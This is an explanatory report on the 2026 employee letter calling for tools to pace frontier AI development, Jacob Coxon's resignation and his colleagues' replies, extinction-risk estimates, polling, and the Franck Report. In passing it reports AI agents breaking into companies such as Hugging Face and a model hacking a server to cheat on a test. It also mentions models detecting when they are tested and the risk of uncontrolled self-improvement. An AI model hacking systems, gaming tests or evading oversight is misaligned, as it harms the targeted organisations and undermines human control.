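In the 2025 debate about speaking out, the Google DeepMind researcher doubted that more than 50 employees of AI companies would ever publicly support a ban. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees signed a joint statement asking for something much milder than a ban. They wanted the US government to help develop ways to slow down automated AI research, in case the world needs them later. The 2024 Right to Warn letter had made demands of the companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic supported this statement.

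### What the signatories asked for

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is about 150 words long. In plainer language, it runs as follows:

1. AI could make the future dramatically better, but nobody can guarantee that.
2. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
3. It is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them.
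4. Industry, government and society may need the option to buy time, so that they can deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.
5. Every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
6. The world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole field.
7. The US government should support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor new models.

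Only the last point is a request. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and they set no date for a slowdown and named no warning sign that should trigger one. A person could therefore sign while thinking the current pace was fine, as Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did. Hadfield commented that AI was not yet advancing dangerously fast but might do so within a couple of years, and that the companies had no effective way to coordinate at the time. His comment appears in *Pacing the Frontier*, a GitHub user's saved copy of the first day's signatures and comments (akrolsmir, 2026).

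The signatories also left "pace" undefined. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the word to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a certain level of capability, in one country or worldwide. It took them most of a week to work out how the United States might do this, and they called their proposals tentative.

The technical tools would have to let rivals check on one another. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power their companies use to automate AI research, each would suspect the other of running secret experiments, so the agreement would need some way to measure what the chips were doing. The governance tools would include laws and institutions. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, who both signed the letter, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle, since a court might treat a deal between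 competitors to slow down as collusion.

### Who signed

The list of signatories grew to 1,224 names by the next day, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 1,324 on 2 August.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did several of the company's co-founders. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two OpenAI co-founders who now work elsewhere, also signed. Mowshowitz found that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was the only major developer conspicuously missing.

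OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. Meta declined to comment.

It is unclear how much of the letter was the employees' own work. According to one Axios article, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Another, *AI's manifesto war* (2026), reports that he credited OpenAI researchers. The letter is stronger evidence of what staff think if researchers helped in a personal capacity than if the company's policy team edited it.

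On the first evening, Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company's employees had signed. Mowshowitz reproduced the figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These percentages are rough. Trask took the employee totals from LinkedIn, where people enter their own employers, and the totals include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers. Some non-technical staff also signed, including a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic. If, to use invented figures, 2,000 of Anthropic's employees did technical work and 450 of them signed, the share of technical staff who signed would be 22.5%, more than twice the share in the table.

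The true share for Google DeepMind may also be lower than 1.9%. Most of these signatories listed their employer only as Google, and at least one worked for Google Cloud, but the share was calculated from a total of 10,219 people, which is far too few to be all of Google.

The table does not show that 90% of Anthropic's staff disagreed with the letter, because many may not have heard of it by that evening and others may have agreed with it but disliked signing things. Mowshowitz also noted that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

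Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names from the public list. This is surprising because the letter was mild and two of the main employers supported it.

### Clear wording or more signatures

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its frankness about automated research, but called the letter "a far cry from real candor". Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, replied to each point.

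| Wording | Soares's criticism | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future is "not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Engineers would close a bridge at once over such a dispute. | Agreed that this was the softest sentence and was sad that it was not stronger |
| "To realize AI's potential" | Treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Thought the criticism too harsh, but would have preferred "potential upside" |
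| "Emerging risks" | The public will think of models escaping from tests, while signatories may mean the end of humanity | The ambiguity was deliberate and right |
| "Security measures" and "oversight" | Of little use once AI is rapidly improving itself | Necessary, even if they are not enough |
| "The option to buy time" | Should have been the option to stop before automated research gets out of control | Preferred Soares's version, but thought the word "stop" would have cost many signatures |

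Mowshowitz defended the letter, arguing that the organisers could not have made it much blunter without losing signatories, or attracted many more signatories without making it vaguer. People with quite different fears could support the same preparations, and he thought they could argue later about whether those preparations were enough.

The signatories' fears differed widely. In August, Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quoted Drake Thomas of Anthropic, a signatory who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40%. Thomas called this a very approximate guess that changed from day to day. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who also signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. A legislator who read only the letter could not have known that one signatory thought an outcome at least about as bad as extinction was almost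 as likely as not.

Earlier letters suggest that a blunt warning does not always deter company leaders from signing. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares two from 2023. One called for a pause in AI development, and Musk was the only AI company leader to sign it. The other warned of extinction but called for no restrictions, and the leaders of all the major companies signed. The organisers of the 2026 letter could therefore perhaps have named the danger more plainly, although a warning of extinction with a request for government action might have been harder to agree on than either alone.

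A later statement by the Future of Life Institute was blunter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it was safe. It had over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatures showed broad public support outside the AI companies for a clear policy. Unlike the 2026 letter, they could not show that people building the systems in rival companies shared a concern.

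### How the news reported it

Many people learned of the letter from headlines, which often changed its request. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opens by saying staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and only in the next sentence describes the actual request, which was for tools. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* adds "if necessary" only below the headline. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, called it a request for regulation, which the letter never mentions.

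Other outlets were brief and accurate. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) included "tools" in its headline. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described a request for help with a slowdown plan and explained that nobody had asked the companies to slow down yet.

Nolan also quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". That was probably true of most of them, but some went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and David Clyde, who works on pre-training there, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. ABC7's headline would have fairly summarized their views, but not the letter that more than a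 thousand people signed.

The word "pace" made this mistake more likely. Mowshowitz admired it because it avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". But few readers outside the field know what it means to pace a frontier, so editors had to translate it. "Slow down" is the obvious translation, and it fits in a headline more easily than "be able to slow down".

Politicians adapted the letter too. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". That describes the request fairly well, but Sanders also demanded that the companies pause immediately, which the scientists had not asked for. In the statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Representative Gottheimer (2026) cited the letter in support of mandatory rules.

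### The charge of self-interest

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the sceptics' objections. The most common was that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Another was regulatory capture, in which established companies help write rules that keep out competitors. The policy analyst Adam Thierer thought it was outrageous that the two leading companies wanted global limits on the whole industry, and he expected those limits to weaken America without restraining China.

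Karpf developed the charge in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), after Amodei had published an essay arguing for an actual slowdown. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

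A company in the lead could gain from a slowdown that stopped others from catching up. But this explains the chief executives' support better than it explains a Meta engineer's signature, since Meta was behind and had not endorsed the letter. The signatories could also have been self-interested and still been right about the danger. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to keep them from designing the rules alone, which was Karpf's main point.

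The standard answer to the objection that they could simply stop is that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals, but this does not explain why the letter offered so little. The AI Daily Brief argued that chief scientists and co-founders had the standing to propose a date or a first draft of the criteria for slowing down, and that "competitive pressure" would sound to outsiders like an unwillingness to stop making money while others still were. Schulman partly agreed, commenting on the letter that he wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

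### Agreement without evidence

Schulman signed mainly to create "common knowledge", which means that people share a belief and know that the others share it. This was missing from the stag hunt that two LessWrong writers had described in 2025. A Google engineer who privately wanted a way to slow down could now see that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta wanted one too. A legislator could see that the worry extended beyond one company and beyond safety teams.

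The letter is weaker evidence of how strongly people felt, because many of them risked little by signing. Anthropic employees, for example, were agreeing with their chief executive. Colleagues also read the same internal reports and persuade one another, so the 1,324 signatures do not represent that many separate investigations. A recruiter's signature counts the same in the total as one from the person who leads pre-training.

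The letter contains almost nothing an outsider could check. The signatories reported that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, but gave no test results, no estimate of how much faster research was going and no account of what had alarmed them. Some of the comments were more informative. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that models were taking on more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that politicians still thought claims about AI's abilities might be marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. More signatures would not convince a politician who suspects marketing, because a company under that suspicion had endorsed the letter.

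Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, addressed this gap in a comment. He agreed with OpenAI's statement that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should decide how fast AI advances, but argued that the public and policymakers can't make such decisions without enough information. He wanted the United States to start with more transparency about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally, how fast they are progressing, and what risks and safeguards they have found. He also thought that transparency alone would not end an international race, and that countries would need ways to verify one another's promises.

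Companies could publish much of that information without waiting for an international agreement. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of it in their reports on research speed. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that if governments regulate only public models, companies may keep their most advanced systems private.

Individual signatories can write much more plainly on their own than in a joint text. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September Pachocki wrote under his own name that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The companies' own requests also became stronger. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

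## Jacob Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had signed the July letter, which politely asked for tools that could slow AI development. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several people who still worked at the two companies replied that they shared his fears. Within days, his announcement had more than 150 million views.

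### The posts and the replies

Coxon had studied mathematics before working on pre-training for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. To Vima, which reprinted a Wall Street Journal interview with him, reports that he changed companies because Anthropic was known for its work on safety. He found that work earnest, but he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

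In posts that Mathrubhumi reproduced at length, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He thought a private company should not be making that gamble, and he asked researchers still in the industry to consider calling for "different conditions".

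He also wrote that staff at these companies "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his post: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought the company was sincerely trying, but admitted that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

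Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He wrote that developers keep going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible ones.

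Marks also described the closest thing the companies have to a plan. Staff would make AI systems good enough at alignment training that those systems could align their successors better than people can align today's models. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the right goals to the next. The chance that ten generations in a row succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The hope is that the systems get better at alignment with each step, in which case later steps might have a much higher than 95% chance of success. But if an early model has a hidden flaw, it could pass the flaw on to every model after it. This description fits with Hubinger's statement that there is no plan, because nobody has shown that the approach works.

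*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, published by The Next Web, reports that Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, also thought the industry needed to slow down. Zeteo listed eight people besides Coxon who had spoken up within 72 hours, six of them current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and asked what had taken them so long. At least two, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Drake Thomas of Anthropic, had already spoken publicly during the summer, though few people outside the field had read their comments.

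The replies cannot show how common these views are, because people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to post than colleagues who thought the subject silly. Nathan Lambert, the AI2 researcher who had commented on the blackmail test in 2025, estimated in the newsletter Interconnects that a substantial group of company staff held views like Coxon's, but was not sure they were a majority.

### Different dangers and different deadlines

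Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next decade, so Hubinger's period is more than twice as long.

| Who | What might happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on X | AI kills everyone | The end of the decade | "Could" |
| Coxon, to the Wall Street Journal | Things are "out of control" | The end of 2027 | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About September 2036 | More than 10% |
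| Marks | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | The next few years | "Could" |

Axios opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade. A reader who combined that sentence with the figure from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, would conclude that he saw a risk of more than 10% by 2030, which he had not said. If his 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. That is not his estimate either, because he said "more than" 10% and may not think the risk is spread evenly.

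Coxon gave no probability. "Could" can mean anything from one in a thousand to nine in ten, so Hubinger might agree that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and still think it far less likely than Coxon does.

### Sorting the claims

The posts mixed facts, experience and judgements, often in one sentence.

| Claim | Kind of claim | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon left before any of his Anthropic equity vested | Fact | Employment and share records |
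| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Mostly fact | Have Anthropic publish what it has, and let other researchers look for gaps |
| More senior staff are more concerned | Fact, if true | An anonymous staff survey, broken down by seniority |
| Senior people sound calmer in the press than in private | Experience | Compare their interviews with anonymous answers from the same group |
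| Models notice when someone is testing them | Fact, learned through daily experience | Run tests and read the models' reasoning |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Examine the reasons |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Judgement | Compare the forecaster's earlier predictions with events |

Marks's remark about seniority is the easiest of these to over-interpret. Senior staff may worry more because they see more evidence, such as results from unreleased models. But they also tend to have joined early. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company devoted to safety, so the first people to join them were probably already more worried than average. A survey could separate the two explanations by also asking people when they joined and how worried they were then.

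Coxon based his claim that senior people soften their language on conversations he described without naming anyone. Other evidence makes the claim plausible. Communications departments prefer to put forward staff who will avoid a damaging headline, and in April Anthropic officially called the industry's progress towards superhuman systems "alarming", which is much milder than "could kill all humans". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", so at least one executive was fairly open about the risk. People also exaggerate among friends, so a researcher's private remarks may be less considered than what the same person tells a reporter, and they are not always a better guide to what that person believes.

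Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" reads like a report of misconduct, but he was milder in interviews. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not think it was currently cutting corners (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He also did not think today's AI threatened civilisation. He objected to the race itself, which he expected would eventually force even a careful company to skip steps. That position is consistent, but probably few of the people who saw his first post read the interviews.

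### What people learned

Very little in the posts would have surprised someone who followed AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers and has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. Elon Musk's public estimates went as high as 20%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe.

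Staff at AI companies had resigned over safety before. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

The replies added more than the resignation did. Colleagues who remain usually say nothing when someone quits and criticises the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether they disagree or are being discreet. This time, the person responsible for alignment science at one of the leading companies said under his own name that the company had no plan for the central problem in his field. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the same point and stresses that Hubinger's 10% was neither a measurement nor a company forecast.

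The wider public may have learned something simpler, which is that people building AI fear it could put the future of humankind at risk. Many probably did not know this, though 58% of respondents in a 2025 poll reported by Government Technology already had the same fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The article compares this to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

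### No documents and no examples

Critics most often complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026) noted in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he shared no emails or screenshots, named no project that anyone could shut down, and described no occasion when leaders ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that such generalities would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon was not a whistleblower, since he had revealed no non-public information.

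Krietzberg was right, and Coxon's interviews partly explain why. Coxon had not seen Anthropic cut corners, so he had no examples of it to document. He could also have faced legal trouble for publishing internal records, since California's law does not explicitly protect people who warn the public. But he also accused OpenAI, where he had spent most of three years. One concrete example from there, described without confidential detail, would have made the accusation much stronger.

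Some evidence was already public. In his post, Marks mentioned the summer's break-ins, in which models from more than one developer had attacked real companies. The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a long reassessment of its own incidents, with many of the details Lorenz wanted. Those documents support the claim that companies do not fully control their models, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction, because a model that breaks into a server to cheat on a test is still very far from one that could kill everybody.

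Forlini also wrote that Coxon suggested no new legislation and did not explain what people should do. This is a little unfair. His posts mentioned agreements between American companies to limit their pace and, if those failed to prevent a global race, a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement. But these were outlines, and they included nothing for an ordinary reader to do. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture had asked in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Coxon's posts contained no answer.

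Forlini did see one advantage in the vagueness. If the first person to speak had produced a folder of documents, colleagues might have felt they needed one too, whereas a short, general statement was easy to join. Because joining was easy, each additional reply deserves less weight than a detailed account.

### Fear, attention and money

Lambert thought the posts spread because "fear is the simplest story". Earlier warnings had not caught on, in Lambert's view, but by September the public was more receptive. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI had solved a famous mathematical problem, and people outside the industry had begun to wonder whether they should care. Coxon had also prepared the announcement, at least by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular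 podcast. Lambert suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups to help spread the news, but considered this normal and did not think anyone had foreseen the result.

Lichtenberg offers a related explanation from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In what they call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A false claim can spread this way as easily as a true one, so the number of views is no evidence for or against what Coxon wrote. Leike's post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's in February had about one million. Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views as the one by Sharma, who had left the same company seven months earlier, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative credibility.

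View counts also exaggerate the size of an audience. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and one person can add several by returning to the same post.

Other critics saw the warning as a sales technique. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and describing its product as powerful enough to end the world could attract investors. Coxon had anticipated this criticism, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He then told Mills that Anthropic employees' equity begins to vest after six months and that he had left after four, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's value.

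This is a good answer to the charge against Coxon. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing both companies of endangering humanity was unlikely to raise its value. The answer does not cover colleagues who stayed. Hubinger and Marks still worked for a company about to sell shares, and nobody outside the company can rule out that some executives welcomed the attention. Yet admitting that the company has no plan for its central safety problem also tends to invite regulation and lawsuits. A marketing department would not have planned for the reaction of David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and demanded that Anthropic's share sale wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

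### Doubts about the danger itself

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, warned a defence industry conference that people can easily slip into a "doom loop" about AI. He described Coxon's announcement as existing fears collected in "one well-written tweet" and argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the possible harms.

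The description is fair, since the fears were not new. But Michael gave no reason to think they were mistaken, and the Pentagon was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. The two were in court over the company's limits on military use of its models, and Michael told reporters that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Two of Michael's three remedies, cooperation between companies and work with government, are close to what Coxon wanted. Michael and Coxon disagree mainly about the free market, which Coxon considers the source of the pressure to cut corners.

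Some computer scientists with no stake in that quarrel were also unconvinced. Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argued that the real danger comes from one narrow kind of agent. Millions of software developers use coding agents every day without alarming results. The agents that attacked real companies had hacking tools, few safeguards and no human supervision, and ran for long periods. Newport proposes that companies stop making that kind of agent more powerful, and he thinks they would lose almost nothing by stopping.

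Newport is right that a coding assistant with ordinary restrictions differs greatly from an agent in a hacking test. The cost of his proposal is harder to accept, because businesses pay well for agents that work for hours without help, and each improvement in persistence or skill makes those agents more useful for both coding and hacking. The proposal also does not address Coxon's main fear, AI that improves itself inside the companies, which requires no hacking tools.

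Lambert disputes that fear. Lambert thinks AI will speed up some parts of AI research, but that other parts will still have to wait for people to decide what to build and how to divide limited resources, and that models remain weak at intuition and creativity. Lambert calls this "lossy self-improvement" and expects no runaway acceleration. Lambert also says that staff at the largest companies, above all Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, but concedes that many of them foresaw AI's progress years before others did. A reader replied beneath the essay that the Hugging Face attack had shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. That is a good reason to worry about control now, although it doesn't show how much worse things could become.

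### How much is 10% worth?

Insiders call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* states that there is no scientific way to determine it. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of how many houses have burned, but no comparable record exists for civilisations that built superintelligence.

Estimates of the chance of doom vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates are also hard to compare because "doom" can mean the death of every human, the collapse of civilisation or the permanent loss of control to machines. Amodei's 25% was for things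 going very badly and Hubinger's 10% was for everyone dying, so Hubinger might be the more pessimistic.

The AI Impacts survey illustrates how uncertain these estimates are. The typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similar disaster from AI in general, but 10% for one caused specifically by people losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different respondents may have answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that wording alone can double an estimate.

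A guess can still be useful. By giving a figure, Hubinger made clear to the public that he did not mean one in a million, which "could" would have allowed. Some decisions don't depend on the exact number. A government that would require outside inspections of AI companies at a 1% risk of extinction doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 5% or 20%. A decision to halt all development for decades, and give up medicines that AI might have found, depends much more on whose guess is closest.

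### The response in politics

The posts soon reached people who rarely discuss AI. Coxon appeared on CNN, Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the opportunity to promote the FRONTIER Act. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

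Coxon deserves only limited credit for the push to restrain AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before he resigned, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" two days before. The White House did not change course after the resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had just persuaded the G20, a group of large economies, to support lighter regulation of AI, and that the president was stressing the need to beat China. Three months after Coxon resigned, none of the main federal bills on advanced AI had become law.

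### The polls that followed

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Forty-seven percent thought American companies should slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

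Coxon feared systems that escape human control, but 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm others, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up 11 points in a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The large increase therefore came before the break-ins, the resignation and the headlines about extinction, and the figure hardly moved afterward. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four points, so the two-point drop does not show that people became more hopeful. The question may also have been the wrong one for detecting Coxon's influence because it was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of superintelligence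 in 2035 while still finding a chatbot useful for recipes.

Distrust had also begun earlier. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Many people were angry about data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from around the time of the resignation in which 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices and 64% did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly.

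An ordinary poll cannot measure how Coxon's resignation affected public opinion, because it cannot show what the same people would have answered in late September if he had quietly taken another job. Any change in answers between March and September would also reflect everything else that happened in between, including the Hugging Face attack, the release of GPT-6 Astra, a summer of arguments about data centres and the start of an election campaign. Even a comparison of polls taken on 7 and 11 September would have included the effects of OpenAI's mathematical proof, announced on the day Coxon resigned, and Anthropic's new incident report, published the day after. Without him, the share of people worried about human survival might have been 20 points lower than the 73% recorded, or it might have been the same.

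A researcher could get closer with an experiment that shows the posts to a random half of a large sample, gives the other half an unrelated article, and compares their answers. That would measure the effect of reading the posts, but not the effect of hearing friends, senators and a country singer discuss them for a week. It would also have worked much better on 7 September than later, when many people in the comparison group would already have seen the posts.

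## What earlier sciences show about experts who go public

Nobody knows yet what the AI warnings of 2026 will achieve, but historians know how an earlier campaign ended, the one begun in 1945 by the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. Social scientists have since studied what happens when experts explain subjects such as nuclear fallout and genetically modified food to the public.

### The Franck Report

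The US government developed the bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project, which had one of its research centres at the University of Chicago. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, seven scientists there finished a secret report on what the bomb would mean for the world. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of humanity knew nothing about. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

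1. Secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics and could find uranium.
2. Having more bombs than an enemy would not make the country safe, because the enemy could strike first without warning.
3. Only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and an agreement would require trust.
4. Dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy that trust. The United States should first demonstrate it to other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

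They added that people who thought an agreement was hopeless should also want to delay. The arms race would begin the morning after the world learned of the bomb, so waiting would give the United States a longer head start.

Their forecasts had mixed success. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But they expected a typical bomb of 1955 to be as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb, and in 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb roughly 750 times stronger. They were also certain that Americans, once informed, would support every attempt to make the use of such weapons impossible, but American voters kept electing governments that built tens of thousands of them.

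James Franck took the report to Washington the next day. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The scientists disagreed among themselves. In a survey of 150 of them in Chicago, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by full use if Japan did not surrender, and 15% wanted the military simply to use the bomb as a weapon, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

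The public could not read any of this until 1946, when Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, persuaded the Army to declassify it. Wellerstein (2012) compared the censored and uncensored versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The censors removed mentions of thorium, a possible nuclear fuel. The Army also used rules meant to protect weapons secrets to hide criticism, cutting purely political passages. One sentence the censors inked out seems to have warned that unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

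### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published its own history of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* describes the history and a series of press releases as the two halves of a planned public relations programme.

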